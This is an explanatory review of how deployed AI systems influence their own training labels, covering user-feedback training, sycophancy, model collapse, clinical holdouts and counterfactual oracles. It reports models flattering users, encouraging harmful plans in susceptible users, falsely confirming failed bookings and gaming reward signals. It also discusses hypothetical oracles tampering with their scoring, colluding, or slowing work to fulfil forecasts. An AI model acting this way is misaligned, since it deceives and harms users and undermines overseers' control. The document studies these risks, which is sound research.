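People often give a heart as they end a conversation, and replies containing "bye" had received hearts twice as often as the average reply. The version with the highest weight learned to say goodbye to people who hadn't finished, sometimes in reply after reply. But the goodbyes account for little of the 28% gain in hearts. Raising their share of replies by about two percentage points, at twice the usual rate of hearts, would increase the total by only about 2%. Most of the gain probably came from a more cheerful tone.

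More hearts are therefore weak evidence of better answers. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals. Even so, its predictions for ten earlier models correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts in live tests of those models. Han, Chen and colleagues suggest using the predictions, alongside other checks, to block releases that would reduce hearts. Users' reactions would then affect both how the company trains each model and which models it releases.

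### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that users' reactions had influenced in both of these ways. It released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

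The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The company had also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the thumbs data had probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account separates the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes.

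Users' reactions also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI first A/B tested the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor check on the thumbs data because both measured whether users liked the answers. OpenAI has since said it will block a launch over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good.

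### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far training on users' ratings can go. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each round, the model talked with these simulated users, received thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and trained on them. The conversations had 128,000 different starting points in four kinds of situation:

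- **Therapy.** Users want to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and reward encouragement.
- **Booking.** The model's booking tool fails, but users cannot see this and give bad ratings if the model admits it.
- **Advice.** Users are unsure whether to try something harmful, and give better ratings later if they try it and enjoy it.
- **Politics.** Users reward agreement with their opinions.

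Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage harmful plans, claim that failed bookings had succeeded, omit the risks of harmful choices and agree with extreme opinions. In the advice conversations, it influenced what users did, which in turn affected their later ratings. Williams and colleagues concede that this part of the set-up is unrealistic.

They then made only some of the therapy users susceptible, meaning that these users rewarded harmful encouragement, while the others rewarded responsible advice. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them.

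A model can learn to give harmful replies to susceptible users even if they make up only 2% of all users. Suppose a harmful reply gets a reward of 1 from a susceptible user and −1 from anyone else, and a responsible reply gets the opposite. Giving everyone responsible replies yields an average reward of 0.96, and fitting the reply to the user yields 1. The averages differ by only 0.04, but in a susceptible user's conversation the harmful reply gets 2 points more than the responsible one. The model can learn from that difference because its reply depends on what it has read about the user.

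Ordinary safeguards worked poorly. Adding safety examples improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the model being trained stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of them instead. Scores on tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change after training, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model's scores matched those from before training.

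The experiment shows that a model trained this way can learn to identify and exploit susceptible users, but it does not measure how common such users are. The researchers chose situations where they expected problems, and no real people took part. They argue that paid raters are harder to exploit in one respect, because a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, whereas a user's messages can reveal a great deal about that user.

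### Choosing between versions by what users do

When a model trains on ratings of its own answers, each update rewards influence on the reader. An update may cover only one reply at a time, but the tests used to decide which version of the model to keep often last much longer.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained the model mostly on paid annotators' preferences, but also on predictions of users' behaviour, such as whether they would send another message within ten minutes. Reinforcement learning adjusted only the final reply in a fixed conversation, so it did not reward replies for their effects on later conversations.

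Meta compared each new version with the current one in a seven-day A/B test on randomly chosen users. After the public launch in July 2024, seven of eight versions increased both how regularly people used the characters (by up to 8.8%) and how much they used them (by up to 19.4%). A version does well in a week-long test if it brings people back during that week, whether because it is better company or because it makes people more dependent on it.

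Live tests can still reveal when a model has learned to exploit its reward model. Meta's reward model scored the twelfth version's answers higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time in user conversations, but people used the characters 2.9% less in the live test. Nie and colleagues now treat a rate above 65% as a warning sign. Live tests cannot reveal in the same way when a model has learned to exploit users, because the tests measure success by users' behaviour.

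Cursor's live retraining is a more favourable case. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a model has more trouble cheating real users than a simulated test, because the users are trying to get something done. This is plausible for code, because bad code often fails visibly. It is less plausible for flattery or a false booking confirmation, which can please the user at the time.

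Two weaknesses in how Cursor turned users' behaviour into rewards encouraged the model to make broken tool calls and ask unnecessary questions. Cursor had been discarding examples with broken tool calls, so the model could avoid a penalty for a likely failure by making one. Cursor now counts these calls as failures. The model could also avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of writing code, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so Cursor changed that part of the reward too.

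### Logs and corrections that train a successor

Most developers don't retrain a model every few hours. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the dominant approach as offline, so a deployed model learns nothing from its use. But a company can save records of that use and train its next model on them.

GitHub, which runs a large site for sharing code, announced that from 24 April 2026 it would train its models on data from individual users of its coding assistant Copilot, unless they opt out. The data include the suggestions users accept or modify and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) confirms that business accounts are exempt. The company had already used data from Microsoft employees and reported that users accepted more suggestions as a result.

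Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Echo* how corrections can become labels. Their system completes code for programmers at Tencent, the Chinese technology company. When it suggests code for a gap in a file, the programmer may accept the suggestion, edit it or write something else. The system waits until the programmer has moved on, then uses whatever code now fills the gap as the correct answer to the original request. Another language model shortens the code and filters out bad examples.

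After the model was trained on 50,000 of these examples, users outside Tencent accepted 38% of its suggestions, up from 25%. A model can raise this share by making suggestions only when it is confident, so Dong and colleagues also measured how much of the users' code the model had written, which rose from 36% to 41%.

The programmer wrote the final code after seeing the old model's suggestion, although Dong and colleagues call that code "irrefutable ground truth". Suppose programmers working alone would use methods A and B equally often to solve a problem. The old model always suggests A, and programmers accept 36% of its suggestions, whichever method they would have chosen. The final code then uses A 68% of the time (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5). If the new model learns to suggest the most common method, it will also always suggest A, and the next set of records will look the same. This does no harm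 if A is as good as B, but if A is a quick workaround, the records will make it look like the programmers' preferred solution. Dong and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that the final code may be a temporary compromise rather than the best solution.

The update in this method does not reward influence, because the final code is already recorded when the new model trains on it, like the profit of 7.8 in the forecasting example. But the choice of training examples can still reward influence. Dong and colleagues decided which kinds of example to include partly by running live A/B tests, and in such a test a suggestion counts as a success even if the programmer accepts it without checking.

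Users' replies can also serve as corrections. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that shows the model a user's next message, compares its original answer with the one it would have given after seeing that message, and trains it towards the second. If someone points out that a recipe has no salt, the model learns to include it. But a user who objects to a correct answer can also change the answer the model is trained towards. In experiments summarised in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, models gave way more readily to an objection in a follow-up message than to the same argument presented side by side with their answer. They were also more likely to give way when the objection included detailed reasoning, even if its conclusion was wrong. Training on such replies could therefore make a model more sycophantic.

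### Text that models have written

A language model first learns by predicting the next word of existing text. Earlier models wrote some of the web text it trains on, so their output supplies some of its labels even if nobody rates or corrects that output.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each model learns from its predecessor's text. They define *model collapse* as a process in which generated data pollute the next generation's training set, so that later models misperceive reality. Rare events disappear first, and eventually the output has little variety or resemblance to the original data.

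The main cause is chance. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates this with a fair die. Suppose you roll the die ten times, never get a 2, and reweight the die to match the results. The new die can never roll a 2, and neither can any later die made the same way. In ten rolls, the chance that at least one number never appears is about 73%. Shumailov and colleagues prove that if this continues, only one value eventually remains, and that each value's chance of being the one left equals its original frequency. A value that made up 1% of the original data therefore has a 99% chance of disappearing. Models also introduce errors because they can't represent the data exactly and their training is imperfect.

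They tested this with OPT-125m, a small Meta language model, and a collection of Wikipedia articles. The first model trained on the articles and then generated a dataset of the same size to train the next model, and so on. When the researchers kept none of the original text, perplexity on real articles rose from 20 to 28. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.) When given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

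### Keeping the old data

In that first experiment, each new dataset replaced the previous one. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue that data on the internet accumulate instead. They trained series of small language models on simple children's stories and had each model write a new set of stories as large as the original. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the models' error on held-out original stories rose with each generation. When the researchers added the new stories to everything collected before, the error stayed level or fell.

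They explain the difference with a simple statistical model. Each generation fits a linear formula to the data, then uses it to produce new labels with fresh random noise. Let E be the first generation's error. If new data replace old data, the error after n generations is

n × E.

If the data accumulate, it is

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E.

The nth dataset is only 1/n of the accumulated data, so its noise moves the formula 1/n as much and adds 1/n² as much squared error. After ten generations, the error is 10 times E if each dataset replaces the last, but 1.55 times E if the datasets accumulate. With accumulation, the error never exceeds 1.65 times E, however many generations follow.

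In this model, accumulation keeps the error from growing without limit, but the error still ends up about 65% higher than it started. The real data matter as well as the amount of data. With equally large datasets made only of generated stories, performance still declined, though more slowly. In a similar experiment with pictures of faces, accumulation slowed the decline without stopping it, and later generations no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses.

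Later results also describe harm that accumulating data does not remove. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data can do worse than one trained only on real data. According to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), adding new real data in every round also prevents collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result because an error can stay within a limit and still stop falling as developers add more data. Researchers also use "model collapse" for several different problems, including unlimited growth in error and loss of variety.

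The experiments simplify the real web, where many companies' models add to the same pool of text. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) cites a projection that up to 74% of new web pages may contain text that AI wrote or modified, and criticises earlier theory for treating collapse as a single chain of models. A company might filter out its own model's text by adding a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern that a program can recognise, but this wouldn't identify text from a rival's unmarked model. In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) studied a simpler case where only a model's own past output returns to its training data. They proved that measures such as data cleaning, watermarking and output filtering help in some settings and fail in others.

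Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the loss would fall hardest on marginalised communities and those with few resources, because collapse removes the least common patterns first. A language with few speakers online might be badly represented long before anyone noticed a change in average English text.

For web text, the main harm is this loss of accuracy and variety. Next-word prediction rewards a new model for matching existing text, and the old model gets no reward if its writing spreads.

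Selection could still favor models that resemble the ones that wrote much of the web. Suppose a company compares two candidates on newly collected web pages, a fifth of which its previous model wrote. Both candidates have a loss of 3.0 on human writing. On the previous model's writing, the candidate that resembles it has a loss of 2.0 and the other has 2.5. Their overall losses are 2.8 and 2.9, so the company keeps the one that resembles the previous model. This advantage would be larger if the previous model had written more of the pages.

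## How can a deployed system obtain labels it did not influence, and at what cost?

A company cannot remove its old models' writing from the web, but it can keep its models from influencing some of the labels it collects from now on. Several practical methods work much like the counterfactual oracle's erasures. A hospital can withhold a model's predictions for a random sample of patients. A bank can give a random sample of applicants the same standard treatment, as with the random approvals of self-employed borrowers. A forecaster can seal its forecasts until the outcomes arrive, and a company can hide the model's answers from its annotators.

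| Method | Routes it closes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly withheld predictions | The outcome and which outcomes people record | Staff may apply what they learned from the model in other cases, and their own decisions can still hide outcomes |
| Default treatment for a random group | The outcome and which outcomes people record | The labeller may see the model's answer |
| Sealed forecasts | All three, if nothing leaks | Other forecasters, or the same system's earlier forecasts, may affect the outcome |
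| Annotators who cannot see the answer | The labeller only | The answer may already have changed the outcome, or decided which cases reach the annotator |

Blinding an annotator to a system's output keeps that output from influencing the annotator's judgment, but not from influencing the outcome being labeled. If a doctor acts on the system's warning and the patient recovers as a result, a reviewer who never saw the warning will still correctly record a recovery, so the warning has influenced the label.

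Withheld predictions and default treatments produce labels that measure different risks. When a hospital withholds a risk score, doctors still treat the patient as they think best, so the label shows the risk under ordinary care. For example, doctors would still send pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, so a model trained on withheld cases would still rate these patients as low-risk. Measuring their risk without intensive care would require a default treatment, such as sending a random group of them home, which would be unethical.

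Sealing a forecast until the outcome is known does little harm if nobody needed it, but people who wanted to act on it get it too late. If developers have saved the model's inputs, they can instead wait for the outcome and then run the same version of the model on those inputs. The answer can't have leaked beforehand because it hadn't been computed yet.

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) warn in *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* that a hospital cannot get a holdout (a group of cases kept free of the model's influence) by picking out patients who received a score but no treatment. If doctors treat 90 of 100 patients with high scores, the other ten are probably the ones who looked healthiest, so their outcomes understate the risk for the rest.

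### What a 1% holdout can measure

If a model scores 100,000 patients a year and the hospitals withhold a random 1% of the scores, they get 1,000 labels that the model did not influence. If 10% of these patients have the bad outcome, the standard error of the estimated rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or about one percentage point, which is small enough to detect a drift in the true rate from 10% to 15%.

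Rarer outcomes need far more labels:

| True rate | Expected events in 1,000 labels | Standard error, in percentage points | Labels needed for a standard error of one-tenth of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 0.95 | 900 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.31 | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.10 | 99,900 |

For an outcome that affects one patient in 1,000, the hospitals would have to withhold nearly every score to reach the precision in the last column. With a 1% holdout, they would have about a 37% chance of seeing no events among the held-out patients.

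Small groups cause a similar problem. If 2,000 patients, or 2% of the total, have a particular condition, a 1% holdout contains about 20 of them, and the standard error for a 10% rate is 6.7 percentage points. To bring it down to one point, the hospitals would have to withhold the score from 900 of the 2,000. They could do this and then reweight by selection probability, but patients with the condition would be much more likely than others to go without the score.

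These figures are for estimating a single rate. Retraining a model takes more labels, because the model has to learn how risk varies from patient to patient.

### Choosing the size of a holdout

A larger holdout trains a better model but leaves more people without its predictions. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost of a holdout of n people, in a population of N, as

k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n).

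Here k₁ is the average cost for a person without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a person whose score comes from a model trained on n holdout cases. The cost can be whatever the score is meant to reduce, such as cases of a disease.

Suppose we count only the cost above that of a perfect score, and k₂(n) = c/n. The total is then about k₁n + cN/n, which is lowest at n = √(cN/k₁). With k₁ = 1 and c = 100, a population of 1 million needs a holdout of 10,000, or 1%, and a population of 100 million needs 100,000, or 0.1%. The holdout's cost per person is therefore much lower for a national health service than for a single hospital.

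The paper's main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Aspirin carries a slight risk, so doctors give it only to women at high risk of pre-eclampsia. The researchers imagined a population with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a score refitted every five years, which gives N = 400,000. They estimated the best holdout size at 10,271 women, or 2.6% of N, with a 90% confidence interval from 8,103 to 12,438. A second method, which makes fewer assumptions about k₂(n), gave 13,313.

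The two holdouts lead to almost the same expected number of cases over five years (8,172 and 8,164), so the exact size matters little near the best value. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise erring on the large side, because the expected number of cases can rise steeply when the holdout is too small. They had no access to the original patient data and estimated the learning curve from synthetic records, so these numbers are only illustrative.

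The paper's figures also imply roughly 15 to 35 extra cases among the 10,271 women in the holdout, because doctors without the score would choose less well whom to give aspirin. (The range comes from two slightly different estimates of the risk without a score.) The score would prevent roughly 600 to 1,200 cases among the other women. But both estimates compare the updated score with no score at all, and a hospital deciding whether to update already has an older one.

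Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues compare using a holdout with keeping the old model and with retraining on everyone. The excess cost of either alternative grows at least in proportion to the population size, N. With a holdout and increasingly frequent updates, it grows only as N^(2/3). In a population 1,000 times as large, the excess cost would be about 100 times as large with a holdout and at least 1,000 times without one. The proof assumes that risks drift gradually, that a model's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and that more accurate scores lead to better care.

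The holdout also has to stay separate from the rest of the population. A doctor who has seen thousands of scores may learn which kinds of patients the model rates as risky and let that affect how they treat patients without scores. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning some doctors only to the holdout, where that is ethical. In some settings, the hospital could instead give holdout patients a score based on expert opinion and not tell doctors which patients have it.

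### Withholding a useful score from patients

Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, set out the ethical objection to holdouts. Doctors have a duty to act in their patient's interest, so they should use a score that helps. A holdout withholds the score from some patients for the benefit of others. Clinical trials usually avoid this objection because nobody yet knows which treatment is better. That defence no longer applies once a score has proved useful, and there would be no reason to keep using a score that hadn't.

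Patients who consent are not a random sample, so a model trained on them may be less accurate for groups that rarely volunteer. Hospitals could instead withhold the score from every patient at a few randomly chosen sites. Patients at the same site would get the same standard of care, but care would depend on where people live, and the chosen sites might not represent the population.

Without a holdout, though, an updated score may underestimate the risk of exactly those patients whom earlier warnings helped. Chislett and colleagues conclude that each option violates some ethical principle and that the answer depends on the score:

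- **SPARRA** predicts a person's risk of emergency hospital admission in Scotland over the next year. Family doctors receive new scores each month and combine them with much other information. Any harm from withholding a score is likely to be small and slow to appear, so a holdout may be defensible.
- **The Epic Sepsis Model** updates its prediction every 15 minutes for patients already in hospital and alerts staff when sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seems likely. A missed alert could be fatal, and the patients are too ill to give proper consent. The paper calls a holdout here a "gross violation" of research ethics.

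The two costs tend to rise together, since the scores patients most need are also the ones that do the most harm when they are wrong. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that if every patient must get a score, everyone will get a less accurate one. (The two papers share two authors, so their support for holdouts is not independent.) Many health systems may not have faced this choice yet. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a 2025 systematic review, suggests that models in clinical use often have no strategy for updating.

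### When several systems forecast the same outcome

Hiding one model's answer does not protect the label if other models' answers can still change the outcome. This is why Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid users from asking a second oracle after the first oracle's answer is erased.

An oracle's label was already too high when a rival always forecast 8. If the rival also keeps learning, the error grows. Suppose two firms' oracles forecast the profit of the company with F = 6, and each firm independently erases one answer in ten. When the first firm erases its answer, the rival's forecast g is still public nine times out of ten. The first oracle's average label is then

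0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × (4.2 + 0.6g) = 4.38 + 0.54g.

If both oracles start at 6 and refit to their average labels, they move to 7.62, then 8.49, and settle at 9.52. A single forecaster trained on published outcomes would reach 10.5, so separate erasures remove only about a fifth of the distortion. The rest remains because each oracle, though it cannot influence its own label, learns from profits that the other has raised.

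If the firms use the same random draw, as a commenter suggested in the 2019 discussion of Dai's post, they erase both answers together and every label is 6. Investors then have no forecast from either firm one time in ten. Without a shared draw, the firms could pool their records and train only on cases that both happened to erase, but that is one case in 100, or one in 100,000 with five firms.

Timing makes coordination even harder. If the label is a company's profit for the year, a forecast that a rival publishes in June can change it even if every firm erased its January forecast, so the firms would have to stay silent about that company all year.

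Hospitals also run several models at once. *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (ACP Internist, 2023) describes a simulation with intensive care data in which using models to predict kidney injury and death impaired their own later performance and that of other models. One of the researchers, quoted in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, recommended that health systems track which patients a prediction has affected. With such a record, a hospital could at least tell which of its holdout labels another model may have influenced.

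Armstrong later described a more deliberate failure in the post *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*. Suppose one very capable oracle forecasts share prices and another forecasts crop yields. Each hides in its answer a design for a dangerous AI that would reward the other oracle. When the first oracle's answer is erased, people may still read the second's and build the AI, which then makes the first oracle's forecast come true. Each oracle therefore gains from the other's published answers, but not from its own.

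The oracles could coordinate without communicating if each predicted that the other would do its part. Armstrong adds that they wouldn't automatically try to, since that depends on how they make decisions, their incentives and the precautions people take. A commenter thought it could happen unintentionally if each oracle simulated a world in which the other's answer was dangerous.

Erasing both answers together would remove the gain, because neither oracle would be scored when the other's answer was public. But the two oracles answer different questions, so firms that coordinated erasures only for forecasts of the same quantity would miss the problem. The scheme requires far more ability than forecasting a profit does. The drift from 6 to 9.52 requires none of that ability, so it is the more practical reason to coordinate.

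### Estimating a prediction's effect without a holdout

Another approach is to let people see every prediction, estimate how the predictions changed the outcomes, and correct for it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call their version *predicting from predictions*. They train a second model whose inputs include the first model's answer as well as the original question. Its target is

E[F | x, do(o)],

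the expected outcome for question x if someone sets the answer to o, whatever the first model would have said.

It is often impossible to determine this quantity from ordinary records. Let x be the profit a company would make without a forecast, and suppose a model always publishes x as its forecast. Every profit in the records is then 1.3x. The true formula, 0.7x + 0.6 × forecast, fits these records perfectly, but so do 1.3x and 1.3 × forecast. If the company with x = 6 receives a forecast of 10 next year, the three formulas predict profits of 10.2, 7.8 and 13. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that whenever the question completely determines the answer, the effect cannot be identified without further assumptions.

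They give three ways out:

- **Random variation.** If a coin toss adds 1 to each forecast or subtracts 1 from it, companies with x = 6 receive forecasts of 5 or 7 and earn 7.2 or 8.4. The difference of 1.2 for a two-point change in the forecast gives the effect, 0.6.
- **A model more complicated than the world.** Suppose profits without a forecast follow a straight line in x, but the model publishes 0.1x². Any curve in the recorded profits must then come from the forecasts. The records would show 0.7x + 0.06x², and 0.06/0.1 is again 0.6.
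- **Answers in categories.** If the model publishes only "strong" or "weak", companies just above and just below the cutoff are nearly identical but receive different answers. A jump in profits at the cutoff shows the effect there.

All three methods require a record of what the model predicted, which public datasets rarely include. They also assume the predictions don't change the inputs, and that a prediction about one company doesn't affect another. The last assumption fails if investors respond to a good forecast for one company by moving money out of a rival. The two methods without random variation also assume that the forecast's effect is simply added to everything else that determines the profit.

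Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the approach on census records, using a formula to add effects of the predictions. When the original predictions came from a fixed linear rule, including them as an input made the second model worse than leaving them out. When the predictions contained a little random noise, the second model did about as well as one trained directly on the new data. Because the researchers wrote the effects themselves, the test can't show how often the assumptions hold in practice.

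Random noise spreads the burden of learning over everyone instead of concentrating it on a few people, as a holdout does. But noise isn't always acceptable either. In lending, it would mean setting interest rates partly at random, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say regulation currently rules out. Noise also reveals only the effects of forecasts that had some chance of being published. If the model always publishes a forecast, the records don't show what happens when it publishes none.

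Boeken and colleagues suggest a way to learn about that case without denying anyone a prediction. Their correction for warnings requires knowing how doctors would have treated patients without the warnings. A hospital can find this out by asking each doctor to record an intended treatment before seeing the prediction. The doctor can then change the plan after seeing it.

Suppose 100 patients have the same file. Doctors intend to treat 20 of them, but after seeing the warnings they treat 60. If 5% of treated patients and 25% of untreated patients die, there are 3 + 10 = 13 deaths. If the doctors had kept to their original plans, there would have been 1 + 20 = 21. A model retrained on the recorded deaths would learn a risk of 13%, while the corrected estimate is 21%.

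This calculation assumes that the files contain everything that affects both the choice of treatment and the risk of death. If doctors could see that the 40 untreated patients were healthier than the rest, the true figure would be above 21. The intended treatments must also be realistic, but doctors who expect to see a score soon may think less hard about their first answer.

Chislett and colleagues doubt that most hospitals could apply such methods, because UK health records often don't capture the treatments that followed a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues add that even a complete record may not show how far a score influenced a decision. Researchers with good records can still use these methods. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) applied such models to 4 million people in the UK, and the best model's predicted risks differed from the recorded ones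 by about 0.1 percentage points on average. But the method assumes that researchers know the causal structure, and a close match with recorded outcomes doesn't test whether the estimated effects of treatment are right.

### Who needs the unpublished outcome?

Warnings are the clearest case. A doctor deciding whether to act on a warning needs to know the risk if nobody acts on it. If an operation leaves every patient with an 8% risk of death, surgeons should operate when the risk without a warning is above 8%. Boeken and colleagues prove that, in a setting like this, predicting the risk without a warning leads to the fewest deaths, with no more operations than that requires.

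A prediction that comes true after publication can be much less useful than one that doesn't. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues imagine a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% with full treatment, and doctors who treat more intensively when the score is higher. A score of 30% might prompt a mild treatment that leaves the risk at exactly 30%. The score would then look perfectly accurate, and retraining would not change it, but the patient would have been better off with a score of 50% because the doctors would have treated more intensively.

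Checking a model's accuracy also requires the outcome that would have occurred if its prediction had not been published, because people may act on a warning and prevent the event, as they do with collision warnings. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. When staff prevent the low blood pressure with prompt treatment, the model appears to have overestimated the risk, so a hospital might abandon a model that works.

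Other people need to know the outcome when predictions are in use. For the 100 patients above, the doctor needs to know that 21 would die without warnings, but a manager planning intensive care beds needs to know how many patients doctors will treat after seeing the warnings. An investor likewise wants to know the profit after the prediction is published. A hospital with a holdout can train one model for the doctor on the holdout labels and another for the manager on the records of all other patients.

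## Do independent labels guarantee that the trained system will not seek influence?

A holdout or a sealed forecast can prevent a system's answers from affecting its labels, so that training never rewards the system for influencing an outcome. But the rewards in training do not determine what the system will do afterwards, because many systems can give the same answers to the training questions and different answers later.

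### Four forecasters with the same training record

Suppose developers train a forecaster on accounts from years when nobody published a forecast, and the company made 6 on average. They then start publishing its forecasts. As in the earlier example of steadier profits, a published forecast f changes the average profit to 4.2 + 0.6f and the variance to 10 − 0.64f. At least four rules fit the old accounts equally well:

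| Rule the system follows | Answer in training | Answer after release |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the profit as if nobody will read the forecast | 6 | 6 |
| Report a figure that it expects to come true | 6 | 10.5 |
| Choose the figure with the lowest expected error | 6 | 12.5 |
| Lower the recorded error by any available means | 6 | Anything, if it can alter the accounts to match |

All four rules have the same loss on the old accounts, so a training program that uses only the loss cannot distinguish them.

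In an online post about oracles trained on historical data, Rubi and Johannes call a system *consequence-blind* if it ignores the effects of its answers when choosing them. An oracle that predicts what would happen if no one read its answers is not necessarily consequence-blind. They compare it to a person asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight. The question is about a fictional world, but the person may pick the answer that impresses friends. Similarly, an oracle could forecast what profits would be if its forecast were never published, and still adjust its figures to affect which questions people ask next.

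Other differences appear only if the system can act after answering. Suppose a model forecasts that a software project will take ten weeks, and its owners then assign it to work on the project. If the model is motivated to make its forecast come true, it has a reason to slow the work down. Rubi and Johannes point out that historical data contain no such opportunities, so a system with this motive would do just as well in training as one without it.

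### Turner's objection and Christiano's answer

Turner objected in 2019 that the program scoring an oracle runs on a physical machine that the oracle might affect. Turner thought that making the machine hard to hack would not be enough, because the developers would still be running a system that looks for ways to hurt them.

In the discussion under *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Dai replied that isolating the answer until the label existed at least seemed much less risky than using reinforcement learning or writing the label after seeing the answer.

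Christiano answered that gradient descent, the usual training method, would not optimise for tampering, since the calculation behind each update includes no path through the scoring machine. He therefore saw tampering as a problem of *inner alignment*, which means getting a trained system to pursue the objective used to select it. (*Outer alignment* is the problem of choosing the right training objective.) The system's objective can differ from the training objective if the system itself searches for answers that serve some goal, because training then favours any goal that produces good answers during training, whether or not it is the intended one.

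An oracle that tampered with its scores to make them perfect would stop changing, because training does not adjust a system whose loss is zero. Christiano observed that the same is true of a system that interfered with training in any other way, or copied itself to another computer, and found it hard to see how anyone could usefully study tampering separately from inner alignment.

Dai accepted this and described two goals that training might produce. A system could aim to reduce the actual distance between its answer and the label, or to reduce the number that the scoring machine prints. If it answers 6 and the label is 7, making the machine print 0 would satisfy only the second goal. But systems with these two goals behave identically when no tampering occurs, so developers would need another way to tell them apart, such as examining how the system works inside.

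Dai then noticed that the goal about actual distance isn't safe either, because changing the label from 7 to 6 also reduces the distance to zero. The oracle might be unable to escape its confinement to change the label, but it would still have a reason to try. Dai concluded that developers really want a system that tries to match the label but pretends that it cannot change it. Dai called this a rather unnatural kind of agent and now thought the inner alignment problem was harder than it had first seemed.

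How unnatural this pretense is depends on the system. A small network that turns company descriptions into profit figures has no concept of a label, so it doesn't need to pretend anything. Dai's difficulty arises for a system that knows how its developers train it and has goals about the result of that training.

Dai later described the remaining advantage of supervised learning more cautiously. Reinforcement learning tries out actions, so it can find a way to hack its reward by chance and then reinforce it. Supervised learning doesn't explore like this, so a supervised system would hack its loss only if it had a goal that led it to do so.

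### Could training produce a system that looks beyond the current question?

Hubinger argued that ordinary training might produce a system whose goals include performing well on later questions, even though no update rewards this. Such systems might be easier to find through training.

In Rubi and Johannes's examples, a system whose goal is to maximise its total accuracy over all questions would benefit from a rapid stream of easy ones, and a system whose goal is to minimise its total error would benefit if people stopped asking. In a fixed training set, answers don't affect which question comes next, so both systems would do as well as one that treats every question separately.

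Dai countered that gradient descent would remove this concern for the future. A far-sighted system probably has some parameters that control how far ahead it looks, and training on the current question's loss would push them down. Suppose the best answer to the current question is 6, but a system that puts weight w on later questions answers 6 + w to influence them. This bias adds w² to the current squared error, so every update reduces w. If each update removes a tenth of w, less than a tenth of the original weight remains after 22 updates.

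This works only if training penalises the system's far-sightedness. A system that recognises old accounts as old can infer that its answers cannot influence anything, so it answers 6 whatever its w, and the updates leave w unchanged. With random erasure, the system cannot distinguish erased episodes from those in which people will read its answer, so it answers 6 + w in erased episodes too, and training corrects the error. Rubi and Johannes likewise note that random erasure could produce a different system from historical training, because the system usually expects its answers to affect the world. Dai's argument is therefore stronger for a counterfactual oracle than for a model trained offline.

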